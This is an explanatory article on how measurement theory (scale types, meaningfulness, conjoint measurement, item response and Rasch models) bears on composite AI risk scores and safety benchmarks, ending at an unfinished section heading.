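# What composite AI risk scores measure: scale types and the comparisons they support

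## What composite AI risk scores are and what a scale type permits

A composite index is a single number or grade that a publisher computes from several indicators, each of which is one item that someone has observed or judged. A composite artificial intelligence (AI) risk score is a composite index of how risky or safe an AI system is, or of how well the company behind it manages the risks. One example is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gives AI companies letter grades. Such a score can combine very different indicators, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answered and an expert's rating of a company's emergency plans.

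International bodies built indices of this kind for countries long before anyone built them for AI. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 of them. It also describes a long dispute over whether to publish a single number at all. Supporters think a single number captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policymakers. Opponents would publish only the list of indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary. The same dispute applies to AI indices, but once a score is published, readers will compare it with other scores, and some comparisons require much more of the score than others.

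Suppose an index gives system A a score of 80, system B 40 and system C 15, with higher scores for safer systems. A reader might conclude that:

- A is safer than B;
- A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C;
- A is twice as safe as B.

All of this is correct arithmetic, but as a claim about safety, each line requires more than the one above it. "A is safer than B" requires only that safer systems get higher numbers. Comparing leads also requires a ten-point gap to represent the same difference in safety at the bottom of the range as at the top. "Twice as safe" requires both of these and a zero that represents no safety at all, and it is not obvious what a system with no safety at all would be.

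### How publishers build an index

The Handbook and the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* both set out the work in ten steps. The steps that most affect the result's scale are choosing the indicators, coding them as numbers, normalising them, weighting them and combining them. Many publishers then group the resulting scores into grades.

Builders choose indicators after deciding what the index should measure, and the European Commission says the two tasks together can take up to two thirds of the total time. Some indicators are already numbers, such as counts or percentages, while others are judgements that the builder has to code. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which presents an AI Pluralism Index for AI providers, rates its ordinal indicators 0, 1 or 2 and converts the ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1. This puts the middle rating exactly halfway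 between the other two, although the order of the ratings alone doesn't justify equal spacing.

Normalisation brings indicators with different units onto a common range. The usual method is min-max, which turns a raw value x into

(x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values in the group under comparison. Multiplying by 100 gives a range from 0 to 100. Say three companies have published 4, 6 and 14 safety evaluations. Min-max turns these into 0, 20 and 100. The gaps keep their proportions (the second gap is four times the first, before and after), but the zero now means "lowest in the group", and the fact that the second company published half as many evaluations again as the first has disappeared. If a fourth company joins with no evaluations, the first company rises from 0 to about 29 without having done anything. The OECD manual lists alternatives, among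 them the z-score, which measures distance from the group's average in standard deviations, and plain ranking, which keeps the order and drops the levels.

The builder then assigns weights to the indicators. The OECD manual calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this applies to equal weights too. If every indicator has the same weight and one topic has ten indicators while another has five, the first topic counts twice as much as the second.

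The builder then applies an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the indicators. This is usually an average, so a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. *Measuring What Matters* averages the coded indicators into a score for each "pillar" of the index, averages those scores over a provider's systems, and then combines the pillars. Because evidence is often missing, it reports three versions of the overall score: a lower bound, a midpoint that uses only the indicators with evidence, and an upper bound. For safety-critical uses, it recommends the lower bound together with a minimum score on each pillar, so that a strong pillar cannot make up for a very weak one.

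When a publisher divides the score range into grades, it discards more information. With a boundary at 70, scores of 69.9 and 70.1 get different grades, while 70.1 and 79.9 may get the same one. An index can therefore start with counts, which support claims such as "twice as many", and end with letter grades, which support only claims such as "at least as good".

### Four scale types

The vocabulary for these differences comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone, can be measured. The committee still had not agreed when it issued its final report in 1940. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone could say what it means to add two sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that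 there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed while still representing the same thing.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963) formalized this idea in *Basic Measurement Theory*. An admissible transformation replaces each number x on a scale with a new number f(x) while preserving everything the scale represents. The set of admissible transformations determines the scale type.

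| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Examples | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing f: if x < y, then f(x) < f(y) | mineral hardness; place on a leaderboard | order |
| Interval | f(x) = ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in °C or °F; calendar dates | order and differences |
| Ratio | f(x) = ax, with a > 0 | mass; energy used in training a model | order, differences and ratios |
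| Absolute | f(x) = x | number of people in a room; a probability | all of these, and the number itself |

In the interval formula f(x) = ax + b, with a positive, a changes the unit and b moves the zero. A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so only the unit can change. An absolute scale, such as a count of people in a room, allows no change. The function f(x) = x is a special case of ax, which is a special case of ax + b, which is one of the increasing functions allowed on an ordinal scale. If no transformation in a wider class changes whether a statement is true, none in a narrower class does either, so a scale that allows fewer transformations supports more statements.

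Authors draw the boundaries between scale types slightly differently. Stevens has no absolute scale and puts counting first among the ratio scales, while Suppes and Zinnes treat it as absolute. "Twice as many" is valid under either classification. Stevens also places a nominal scale below the ordinal one, on which numbers are only labels, as on football shirts. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements by the same scheme. On this account, a leaderboard rank is ordinal, while training time, energy consumption and parameter count have true zeros and are ratio-scaled.

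When it is unclear what type of scale a number is on, Stevens proposed asking how one could change the values and still use them for the same purpose. If one could add a constant to every value, the scale is not a ratio scale. If one could square or cube the values, it is not even an interval scale.

The test can be applied to the three systems with scores of 80, 40 and 15. Adding 20 points to each gives 100, 60 and 35. A still leads B by 40 points and B still leads C by 25, but A's score is now 1.67 times B's instead of twice B's. Taking base-10 logarithms of the original scores gives about 1.90, 1.60 and 1.18. The order is the same, but A's lead over B (0.30) is now smaller than B's lead over C (0.43). If a publisher cannot explain why the original numbers are better than the logarithms, the scale is ordinal and supports only comparisons of order, such as "A is safer than B".

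### Meaningful statements

Suppes and Zinnes turned this into a definition in 1963. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. The mathematician Fred Roberts remarks, in a passage reproduced in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, that this idea is already inherent in Stevens' treatment, though Stevens never states it.

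Suppes and Zinnes give the example that the novelist Stendhal "weighed 150" on 2 September 1839. Nobody can call this true or false without knowing the unit. But we don't need the unit to judge a claim that the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's was 1.42 on a given day, because the ratio is the same in pounds and kilograms.

The Fahrenheit and Celsius scales have an arbitrary zero as well as an arbitrary unit, so the ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares 80°F with 40°F. The first reading is twice the second. Converted to Celsius by C = 5/9 × (F − 32), the temperatures are 26.67°C and 4.44°C, and the first is six times the second. Neither ratio is the right one. Suppes and Zinnes observe of a similar case that if the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary,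 some meteorological experiment would have to be able to distinguish the two scales, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

Ratios of differences stay the same when the temperatures are converted. With a third temperature of 15°F (−9.44°C), the gap between the first two readings is 40 degrees Fahrenheit and the gap between the last two is 25, a ratio of 1.6. In Celsius the gaps are 22.22 and 13.89, which give the same ratio, because subtraction removes b from the formula and division then removes a. So on an interval scale "A's lead over B is 60% larger than B's lead over C" is meaningful, while "A scores 10% higher than B" is not.

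Roberts and colleagues make the same point about "10% higher", but their example is wrong. They suppose that one climate policy achieves a 10% larger temperature decrease than another, and write that this could be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. A decrease is a difference between two temperatures, so zero means no change in either unit, and a decrease that is 10% larger in one is 10% larger in the other. The same distinction applies to risk scores, where "20% better" may compare two scores or two improvements in a score. On an interval scale, the percentage is meaningful only when it compares improvements.

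A meaningful statement can be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago", which is meaningful because it is false in every unit. The truth of a meaningless statement depends on a choice that somebody made for convenience. The psychologist Joel Michell, whom Roberts and colleagues cite, objects that calling such statements meaningless encourages people to disregard them even when they should not. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their condition for meaningfulness may be necessary but not sufficient.

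The definition also determines which averages can be compared. On an interval scale, replacing every x by ax + b, where a is positive, replaces every mean m by am + b, so the group with the higher mean still has the higher mean. On the same scale, it is meaningless to say that the sum of two days' temperatures exceeds the temperature of a third day. Both statements involve addition, which is why Suppes and Zinnes insist that meaningfulness applies to a whole statement and never to an operation alone.

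Comparing means is not meaningful on an ordinal scale, because the result can depend on how the ratings are coded. Suppose an assessor uses one rubric to rate two companies 0, 1 or 2 on each of three indicators. Company P gets 0, 2 and 2, and company Q gets 1, 1 and 1. If the score's builder codes the ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, P averages 0.67 and Q averages 0.5. If the builder instead decides that the middle rating is nearly as good as the top one and codes them as 0, 0.8 and 1, P still averages 0.67 but Q averages 0.8. Both codings preserve the order of the ratings. The median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, is 2 for P and 1 for Q, and P's median remains higher under any recoding that preserves that order.

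Stevens granted means on ordinal data "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, but he added that they are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. For P and Q, the reader therefore needs to know how unequal the steps are. The ratings don't contain that information, and the builder who chose 0.5 for the middle rating has in effect assumed how the steps compare.

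### Scale type and validity

Validity is separate from scale type. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. They imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise and gives a count on an absolute scale, so a claim of "twice as many" is either true or false, but the count has nothing to do with safety. Conversely, a scratch test is a valid way to find out which of two minerals is harder, even though its scale is only ordinal.

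The gap can be large in real safety tests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks, each made up of a set of prompts and a scorer, an AI model instructed to judge the answers. They had 13 open-source language models answer every prompt once, then gave each answer to all five scorers, so differences between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring alone.

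One of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions, has a scorer that treats almost any answer as unsafe. On the benchmark's own prompts, it produced a violation rate (the share of responses judged unsafe) of 0.974. The other four scorers gave the same answers rates of roughly 0.45, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.12. The lowest rate came from JailbreakBench, whose scorer looks for specific harmful details. Each rate is a share, so its zero and unit are not arbitrary, and under any one scorer it is meaningful to say that one model has twice the violation rate of another. But the highest rate is about eight times the lowest, and readers cannot work out from the rates alone which definition of "unsafe" matches the harm they are worried about.

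Even the order of the models depended on the combination used. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separates the models, and ranked them under each remaining combination. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, but one model that its developers had adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions. Ranks were least stable in the middle of the table, where a buyer or regulator would most want a fine comparison.

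*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes the requirement that differences between a benchmark's scores can be compared in an interpretable way from the requirement that its tasks relate to the real-world harms they stand in for. Improving the scale does not fix tasks that relate poorly to those harms. Stevens likewise warned in 1946 that scales of the same mathematical type need not be equally precise, accurate or useful.

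Suppes and Zinnes point out that no one can determine a published score's scale type from the numbers alone, because it depends on what the numbers represent and which observed relations they preserve. The figures 80, 40 and 15 could be temperatures, places in a queue or counts of failed tests. There are four main views of what gives a risk score its scale. Representational theorists, including Suppes and Zinnes, ask for a proof that observable comparisons between the systems have the structure that the scale type presupposes. Psychometricians, who measure abilities and attitudes, fit a statistical model, such as an item response model, to test responses and take the scale from the model. Risk analysts prefer to score probabilities and expected harm, so that the number refers to events and losses in the world. Metrologists, who study measurement in the physical sciences and engineering, require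 a stated uncertainty and a reference standard to which others can trace the score.

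## The view that a scale must be proved from observable comparisons

Representational measurement theory starts from the rule that numbers may represent only relations already found among the things compared. Its standard work is *Foundations of Measurement*, by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, whose first volume appeared in 1971. Anyone can check without numbers whether one rod is twice as long as another, by laying two copies of the shorter rod end to end and seeing whether they reach exactly as far as the longer one. A representational theorist would ask for an equivalent check before accepting the claim that "system A is twice as risky as system B".

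The rule is needed because relations between numbers hold whatever the numbers stand for, so 80 is twice 40 even if the things being scored don't stand in that relation. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives the example of multiplying two debts. If debts are written as negative numbers, their product is positive, but that result doesn't describe anyone's finances. Rizza thinks the social sciences are especially exposed to arbitrary manipulation of numerical indices, and composite AI scores have the same weakness.

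### The two theorems

The theory links an empirical relation to a numerical one. On the empirical side are things and the relations that people can observe between them, such as rods and "at least as long as". On the numerical side are the real numbers and "greater than or equal to". Write a ≿ b for "a has at least as much of the property as b". A scale is a mapping f that gives each thing a number so that

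a ≿ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

If people can observe further relations, f has to preserve those too. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations a homomorphism. It can be many-to-one, because two rods of equal length get the same number.

Each scale needs two theorems. In 1963, Suppes and Zinnes had already called proving them the two fundamental problems of measurement. A representation theorem gives axioms on the observable relations under which a suitable mapping f exists. A uniqueness theorem describes how any two suitable mappings are related. The admissible transformations are the changes that turn one suitable mapping into another, so which ones a scale allows must be proved.

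### Order, joining and trade-offs

The simplest case is an order. Suppose an assessor compares a finite group of AI systems in pairs, with a ≿ b now meaning "a is at least as risky as b". The comparisons must be connected, so that a ≿ b or b ≿ a (or both) holds for any two systems. They must also be transitive, so that a ≿ b and b ≿ c imply a ≿ c. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call such a relation a weak order.

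Each system's number on the scale is the count of systems in the group that it is at least as risky as, including itself. If a ≿ b, then by transitivity a is at least as risky as everything that b is at least as risky as, so a's number is at least as high as b's. If a ≿ b does not hold, then b ≿ a by connectedness. In that case b's count includes everything in a's count plus b itself, which a's count excludes, so b's number is higher. The numbers therefore match the order, which proves that a scale exists. Any increasing function of the counts also preserves the order, so the scale is ordinal.

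Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901 worked out what changes when people can also join the things they compare. Write x∘y for the rod made by laying x and y end to end. In the version that Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, present, rods must form a weak order and satisfy five more conditions:

- Replacing a part with a longer one never makes the whole shorter (monotonicity).
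- The grouping makes no difference to the length: (x∘y)∘z equals x∘(y∘z) (associativity).
- The whole is longer than either part (positivity).
- If x is longer than y, some rod is short enough to join to y without overshooting x (solvability).
- Enough copies of any rod, however short, will outreach any other rod (the Archimedean condition).

Copies of one short rod then work like the marks on a ruler. If seven copies fall short of x and eight overshoot it, x is between 7 and 8 units long, and a shorter unit narrows the range. The resulting scale satisfies f(x∘y) = f(x) + f(y). Adding a constant b to every length would break this equation, because the left side would grow by b and the right side by 2b. Multiplying every length by the same positive number preserves the equation, and the uniqueness theorem shows that no other change does, so length is a ratio scale.

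Joining rods supports "twice as long" partly because people agree to represent joining by addition. If each rod were instead assigned the number 2 raised to the power of its length, joining rods would multiply their numbers. Narens and Luce give the example of velocities, which classical physics combines by ordinary addition and relativity combines by a different formula.

Norman Campbell, a physicist on the British Association committee that reported in 1940, believed that all fundamental measurement required a joining operation, such as laying objects end to end. Sensations cannot be joined like this, so Campbell concluded that they could not be fundamentally measured. In 1964 Luce and John Tukey published an alternative, additive conjoint measurement, which requires two factors that trade off against each other instead of a joining operation.

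Suppose the factors are an attacker's skill and the safeguard on an AI system, and testers can rank all nine combinations below by risk, from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest).

| | Strong safeguard (b₁) | Medium safeguard (b₂) | Weak safeguard (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (a₁) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Trained attacker (a₂) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Expert (a₃) | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The question is whether skill and safeguard can each have a score such that the sum of the two reproduces the ranking. One requirement is independence: the order of the skills must be the same under every safeguard, and the order of the safeguards the same for every attacker. The table passes, because the ranks rise along every row and down every column. A stricter requirement is double cancellation:

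if (a₁,b₂) ≿ (a₂,b₁) and (a₂,b₃) ≿ (a₃,b₂), then (a₁,b₃) ≿ (a₃,b₁).

To see why additive scores require this, let s be the skill scores and g the safeguard scores. The two premises are then s₁ + g₂ ≥ s₂ + g₁ and s₂ + g₃ ≥ s₃ + g₂. Adding them and cancelling s₂ and g₂, which appear on both sides, gives the conclusion, s₁ + g₃ ≥ s₃ + g₁.

In the table, a novice facing the medium safeguard (rank 3) is a greater risk than a trained attacker facing the strong one (2). A trained attacker facing the weak safeguard (8) is a greater risk than an expert facing the medium one (7). Double cancellation then requires a novice facing the weak safeguard to be at least as great a risk as an expert facing the strong one. The ranks are 6 and 5, so the condition holds. Adding skill scores of 0, 2 and 6 (novice, trained, expert) to safeguard scores of 0, 3 and 8 (strong, medium, weak) reproduces the whole ranking.

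Now suppose that experts find a partial way around the strong safeguard, so the expert facing it moves up to rank 6 and the novice facing the weak safeguard drops to 5. The ranks still rise along every row and down every column, and both premises still hold, but the conclusion is false. No additive scores can reproduce this ranking, so a publisher who adds skill points to safeguard points will put at least one pair of combinations in the wrong order, whatever weights the formula uses. Risk can still be measured on an ordinal scale, because the nine combinations still have an order.

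Even the original table does not produce an interval scale. Skill scores of 0, 1 and 4 with safeguard scores of 0, 2 and 5.5 give the same ranking as the earlier scores, but they make the step from trained attacker to expert three times the step from novice to trained attacker, rather than twice. The ranking does show that the step to expert is larger, because that step outweighs the change from a strong to a medium safeguard, which outweighs the step from novice to trained attacker. The table therefore supports more comparisons than an ordinal scale but fewer than an interval scale. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies the uniqueness of additive scores when each factor has finitely many levels.

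To determine the spacing, testers need many finely graded levels. They can use the change from a strong to a medium safeguard as a yardstick. They first look for the skill level at which an attacker facing the strong safeguard is exactly as risky as a novice facing the medium one, then look for the next level in the same way, starting from that one. The steps in skill are equal because each offsets the same change in safeguard. According to Narens and Luce, psychologists used this kind of construction for loudness in the 1970s.

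If such levels exist and the Archimedean condition holds as well, any two sets of additive scores differ only in their zeros and in a shared unit, so the scores form an interval scale. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that physicists usually represent such trade-offs as a product, which logarithms turn into a sum. The ranking alone therefore cannot show whether a risk formula should add its two factors or multiply them.

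### Applying the tests to AI systems

Suppose system X gives more help to people who want to misuse it, while system Y is more likely to escape its operators' control. An assessor may have no basis for saying either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, in which case the order is not connected. Recording a tie doesn't solve the problem. Let X′ be a version of X that gives slightly more help to people who want to misuse it and is otherwise identical. X′ is riskier than X, but such a small change is unlikely to settle the comparison with Y, so the assessor would record a tie between X′ and Y too. X and X′ would then both have Y's number, although X′ is riskier.

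Perrier lists incomplete orderings among the obstacles to measuring AI and suggests that partial or multi-dimensional orderings may be necessary. For X and Y, that would mean separate scores for misuse and loss of control. A publisher can still rank every system by weighting and combining the two scores, but the order of X and Y then comes from the weights rather than from an observed comparison. Readers can rely on the combined ranking only where one system is worse on both scores, since any positive weights would give the same result.

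Transitivity can also fail, for example when "riskier" means "worse on most hazards". Suppose three systems are ranked on three hazards, from worst to best: X, Y, Z on misuse; Y, Z, X on loss of control; and Z, X, Y on privacy. Then X is riskier than Y, Y is riskier than Z, and Z is riskier than X, so no assignment of numbers to the systems can represent these comparisons.

Small differences cause a milder problem. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* notes that even comparisons of physical magnitudes establish only approximate equality, which is not transitive. If a test cannot separate violation rates less than three percentage points apart, a system at 10% ties with one at 12%, which ties with one at 14%, but the test can separate 10% from 14%. Roberts and colleagues describe semiorders for such cases, where one thing ranks above another only if its number is higher by more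 than a fixed threshold. The publisher keeps a numerical scale, but differences smaller than the threshold no longer affect the ranking of two systems.

A ratio scale like the one for rod length requires a joining operation, and it is hard to say what that would be for AI systems. The nearest equivalent of laying rods end to end is deploying two systems side by side. Positivity then requires two copies of a system to be riskier than one, but if the same trick works on both, an attacker who can already use one copy gains little from the second. Positivity can also fail if the second system is a monitor that screens the first one's outputs, because the pair may be safer than the first system alone. Monotonicity can fail too, because a system that plans chemical syntheses may be more dangerous alongside a harmless program for running laboratory equipment than alongside a chatbot that is riskier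 on its own.

Another way to join two systems is to send half the users to each. Two copies of one system are then as risky as one, and a mixture of two different systems falls somewhere between them, as temperature does when two gases are mixed. Narens and Luce describe conditions under which such an operation supports a scale based on weighted averages. Averaging works the same wherever the zero is placed, so this is at best an interval scale. Risk may not average this way, however, because an attacker who can open new accounts until the weaker system answers will always face that system.

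Joining works for some quantities that matter to AI risk. The energy used by two computing jobs is the sum of what each uses. Luce and Suppes also show that "at least as probable as" behaves much like a comparison of lengths. The counterpart of laying two rods end to end is taking two events that cannot both happen and forming the event that either happens, whose probability is the sum of theirs. So the claim that one system is twice as likely as another to cause a given accident has an additive structure, which the claim that it is "twice as risky" lacks.

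Conjoint measurement is more promising for risk as a whole, because testers can vary attackers and safeguards without joining any systems. It still requires independence, which is easy to violate. For example, one safeguard might block plainly worded harmful requests and another might block disguised ones. Novices, who ask plainly, would be more dangerous under the second safeguard, and experts, who disguise their requests, would be more dangerous under the first. Which safeguard is stronger would then depend on the attacker, so a single score for each safeguard could not rank them correctly for both groups.

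Many AI indices ask experts for numbers instead of comparisons. Stevens did the same with loudness. He asked listeners to assign numbers to sounds and treated the answers as a ratio scale. Narens and Luce object that intuition is not enough to justify this, because scale type depends on an explicit model of what the listeners are doing. Narens later supplied such a model, and Rizza reports that experiments have confirmed its key condition. Roughly, if listeners find a sound twice as loud as a given one, and then a sound three times as loud as that, they should reach the same loudness as when they do the tripling first. An index publisher could give its experts a similar task, with AI systems in place of sounds.

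Luce and Suppes are equally strict about tests of ability. Testers count the correct answers and adjust the counts to fit a normal distribution. Luce and Suppes do not regard this as representational measurement, because nobody has supplied any axioms. Most AI benchmarks also count correct answers. The count is an absolute scale for the number of correct answers, but that doesn't show that equal differences in the count correspond to equal differences in capability or risk.

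### Perrier's programme

Perrier proposed in 2025 to build a measurement theory for AI from several existing fields. Representational theory would determine what scale an attribute supports. Measure theory, the mathematics behind probability, would describe the possible states of a system and the events that observers can distinguish. Metrology and psychometrics would supply methods for calibrating instruments and for inferring properties that nobody can observe directly. Perrier divides AI systems into five layers, from hardware up to social context, and expects different layers to need different methods. For example, an engineer can measure a chip's power use against physical standards, but measuring alignment with human values requires something closer to a psychological test.

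One proposal would require anyone making a measurement claim to declare four things: the objects and the observed relations between them, the numerical system, the mapping from one to the other, and the transformations that leave the information intact. This is easy for energy use. The objects are computing jobs, which one can order by consumption and run one after another. The numbers are the positive reals with addition, the mapping is a meter reading, and the transformations are changes of unit. The publisher of an overall risk score would struggle with the first item, because it would have to say what observation shows that one system is at least as risky as another.

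Perrier's table of scale types gives model architecture as its example of a nominal scale. Its example of an interval scale, which Perrier calls hypothetical, is a capability score from an item response model. The table contains no measure of risk, and its ratio scales, such as training time, all describe a model's size or the resources that went into it.

Perrier's paper is an extended abstract that leaves the fuller theory to later work. It does not state axioms for "at least as risky as", test any axioms on real systems or prove a representation theorem for a particular AI attribute. Perrier calls finding the right scale type for each attribute a major theoretical challenge. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* also draws on measurement theory, but to identify recurring assumptions in how benchmarks report scores. It does not exhaustively code the benchmarks' measurement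 properties.

### Quantity as a hypothesis

Joel Michell, the psychologist who objected to the word "meaningless", holds that work of this kind must come before any measurement. He argues that whether an attribute is a quantity at all is an empirical hypothesis, which may be false. According to *Measurement in Science*, Michell accuses psychometricians of not seriously trying to test this hypothesis, and of adopting a definition of measurement so loose that it hides the omission. Stevens defined measuring as assigning numerals according to a rule, which would allow almost any AI index to count as a measurement. On Michell's view, a publisher who reports that one company is 20% safer than another has assumed that safety is a quantity, which the publisher could have tested.

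One reply is that the axioms are too strict for real data. Suppose the risks in the table are success rates, and the true rates are 31% for novices facing the weak safeguard and 30% for experts facing the strong one. These true rates satisfy double cancellation. But if testers make 200 independent attempts at each combination, the two measured rates will be in the wrong order about four times in ten. When that happens and the other ranks stay the same, the data will violate double cancellation. Measuring rods raises the same problem, since comparisons of similar lengths can produce ties that are not transitive, yet nobody concludes that length is not a quantity. Statisticians have developed tests of whether the violations are larger than chance would explain.

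Rizza cites a warning from *Foundations of Measurement* that a finite set of results may also satisfy the axioms that testers can check and still have no numerical representation. To check for one, testers can write the observed ranking as a list of inequalities and look for numbers that satisfy all of them.

The philosopher Eran Tal objects that physicists rarely collect comparisons first and then assign numbers. Rizza agrees about physics but denies that measurement theory requires this order, since researchers can also start from numbers and work out which comparisons those numbers encode. Rizza's point makes the demand on AI indices more reasonable. A publisher need not begin with pairwise comparisons, but should be able to say, without using numbers, how a system scoring 80 differs from one scoring 40.

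Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that psychometricians do test, indirectly, whether an attribute is a quantity. They fit a statistical model that assumes it is, then check whether people's responses match the model. A good fit is evidence for the assumption. Some psychometricians regard one such model, the Rasch model, as a probabilistic form of conjoint measurement. This defence applies only to those who run the test. A publisher who codes ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1 and averages them has neither checked double cancellation nor fitted a model that could fail to match the data.

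## The view that a fitted statistical model can supply the scale

Borsboom and Mellenbergh defended ordinary psychometric practice in their reply to Michell. Psychometricians suppose that each test-taker has some amount of a latent trait, such as ability, that nobody can observe directly, and they write a formula for how the trait affects the answers. The scale of the trait is part of this hypothesis, so they keep it only if the formula predicts answers well, including answers left out of the fitting. Otherwise they change the formula or drop the assumption that one trait explains the answers.

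### Item response theory

The main family of such formulas is item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as placing individuals and test items on one unobservable continuum. In a common version, the probability of a given response is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's position on the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its slope, which determines how sharply P rises as θ passes b. The response would be a correct answer on a mathematics test and could be compliance with a harmful request on a safety test. In the safety example, θ would be a system's tendency to comply, and b would be how hard it is to get that request answered. P is 50% when θ equals b. With a slope of 1, P is 73% when θ is one unit above b and 88% when θ is two units above.

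The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the probability of compliance divided by the probability of refusal. Rearranging it gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b),

so each extra unit of θ adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds. On a prompt with a slope of 1, it multiplies the odds by about 2.7 wherever on the scale the system starts.

Data can contradict this model. The log-odds for each prompt are a linear function of θ, so plotting the log-odds for one prompt against those for another should put all the systems on a straight line, apart from sampling error. If some systems refuse requests about weapons but answer requests about fraud, and others do the reverse, the points will scatter and one θ per system cannot describe their behavior.

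This check is easier with AI systems than with people, who remember questions they have already been asked. A tester can put the same prompt to an AI system in hundreds of separate sessions and estimate P directly. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* argues that this makes the cancellation conditions of conjoint measurement testable in AI evaluation. Its caveats include sampling error, the possibility that several traits are involved, and "link freedom", the freedom to choose a different curve relating trait to probability.

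### What the fit determines

Suppose an analyst replaces every θ by cθ + d, with c positive, every b by cb + d, and every a by a/c. The exponent becomes

(a/c) × ((cθ + d) − (cb + d)) = a(θ − b),

so every prediction stays the same. A system at 1 facing a prompt of difficulty 0 and slope 1 complies with probability 73%. With c = 10 and d = 100, the system is at 110, the difficulty is 100 and the slope is 0.1, and the probability is still 73%. No amount of data can reveal the "right" zero or unit.

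Only linear relabellings of θ preserve the logistic formula. Suppose f(θ) also satisfies it, with slope a′ and difficulty b′ for some item. Both versions must give the same log-odds, so a(θ − b) = a′(f(θ) − b′) for every θ, which makes f(θ) a linear function of θ. The admissible transformations are therefore those of an interval scale, provided that a relabelling must preserve the logistic formula.

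If the analyst may also redraw the curve, the interval scale disappears. Let φ = exp(θ) and β = exp(b). The same probabilities are then

P = φᵃ / (φᵃ + βᵃ).

Three systems at 0, 1 and 2 on the θ scale are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the φ scale. The two gaps are equal on the θ scale, but on the φ scale the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one. Both formulas predict every response equally well, so no test result can be evidence for one over the other. A formula with the same predictions can be written for any increasing function of θ.

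A claim that two gaps are equal therefore depends on the choice of the logistic curve. A publisher can still make the claim precise by stating that, on any given prompt, crossing either gap multiplies the odds of compliance by the same factor. Readers can then decide whether they care about odds. The usual numbers for length also depend on a choice, but adding them corresponds to laying rods end to end.

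### The dispute over the Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a stricter version, in which every item has the same slope. With the slope set to 1, the log-odds are θ − b. When two systems face the same prompt, b cancels, so their log-odds differ only by the difference in θ. If system X has three times system Y's odds of complying with one prompt, it must therefore have three times Y's odds on every other prompt. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. The model also makes the number of prompts a system complied with a sufficient statistic for θ, meaning that knowing which prompts it complied with adds no further information about θ.

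Supporters conclude that the Rasch model provides measurement in a sense that other item response models do not. Because P depends only on θ − b, the probabilities satisfy the cancellation conditions of conjoint measurement. With enough finely graded systems and prompts, additive scores then form an interval scale whether or not the curve is logistic. When data don't fit the model, supporters often revise the test, while other statisticians usually add parameters to the model. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses Rasch diagnostics to show that candidates and items in its aviation English test belong on one scale.

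In 2008, Michell raised an objection he called the Rasch paradox. If testers could remove whatever makes responses random, the curve would steepen until each system complied with every prompt easier than its θ and refused every harder one. The responses would then show only order, because the information about distances comes from the randomness. A test with less error would therefore support a weaker scale.

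Supporters can answer that randomness is a real feature of how people respond, but the operator of an AI system partly controls its randomness through a setting called temperature. In experiments on two Llama 2 chat models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the average success rate of single attacks mostly unchanged, except at the highest settings. But it lowered the success probability on many prompts and raised it on many others from practically zero to slightly above zero. A scale whose distances are based on such probabilities would have to specify the temperature.

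The Rasch model's trade-off between trait and difficulty can also be written as either a sum or a product. With equal slopes of 1, the multiplicative form is φ/(φ + β). The model therefore replaces an assumed curve with a testable claim about how trait and difficulty trade off, but calling gaps on the scale equal still depends on choosing the additive form. Even this limited justification is unavailable for an index whose items have different slopes.

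### The Epoch Capabilities Index

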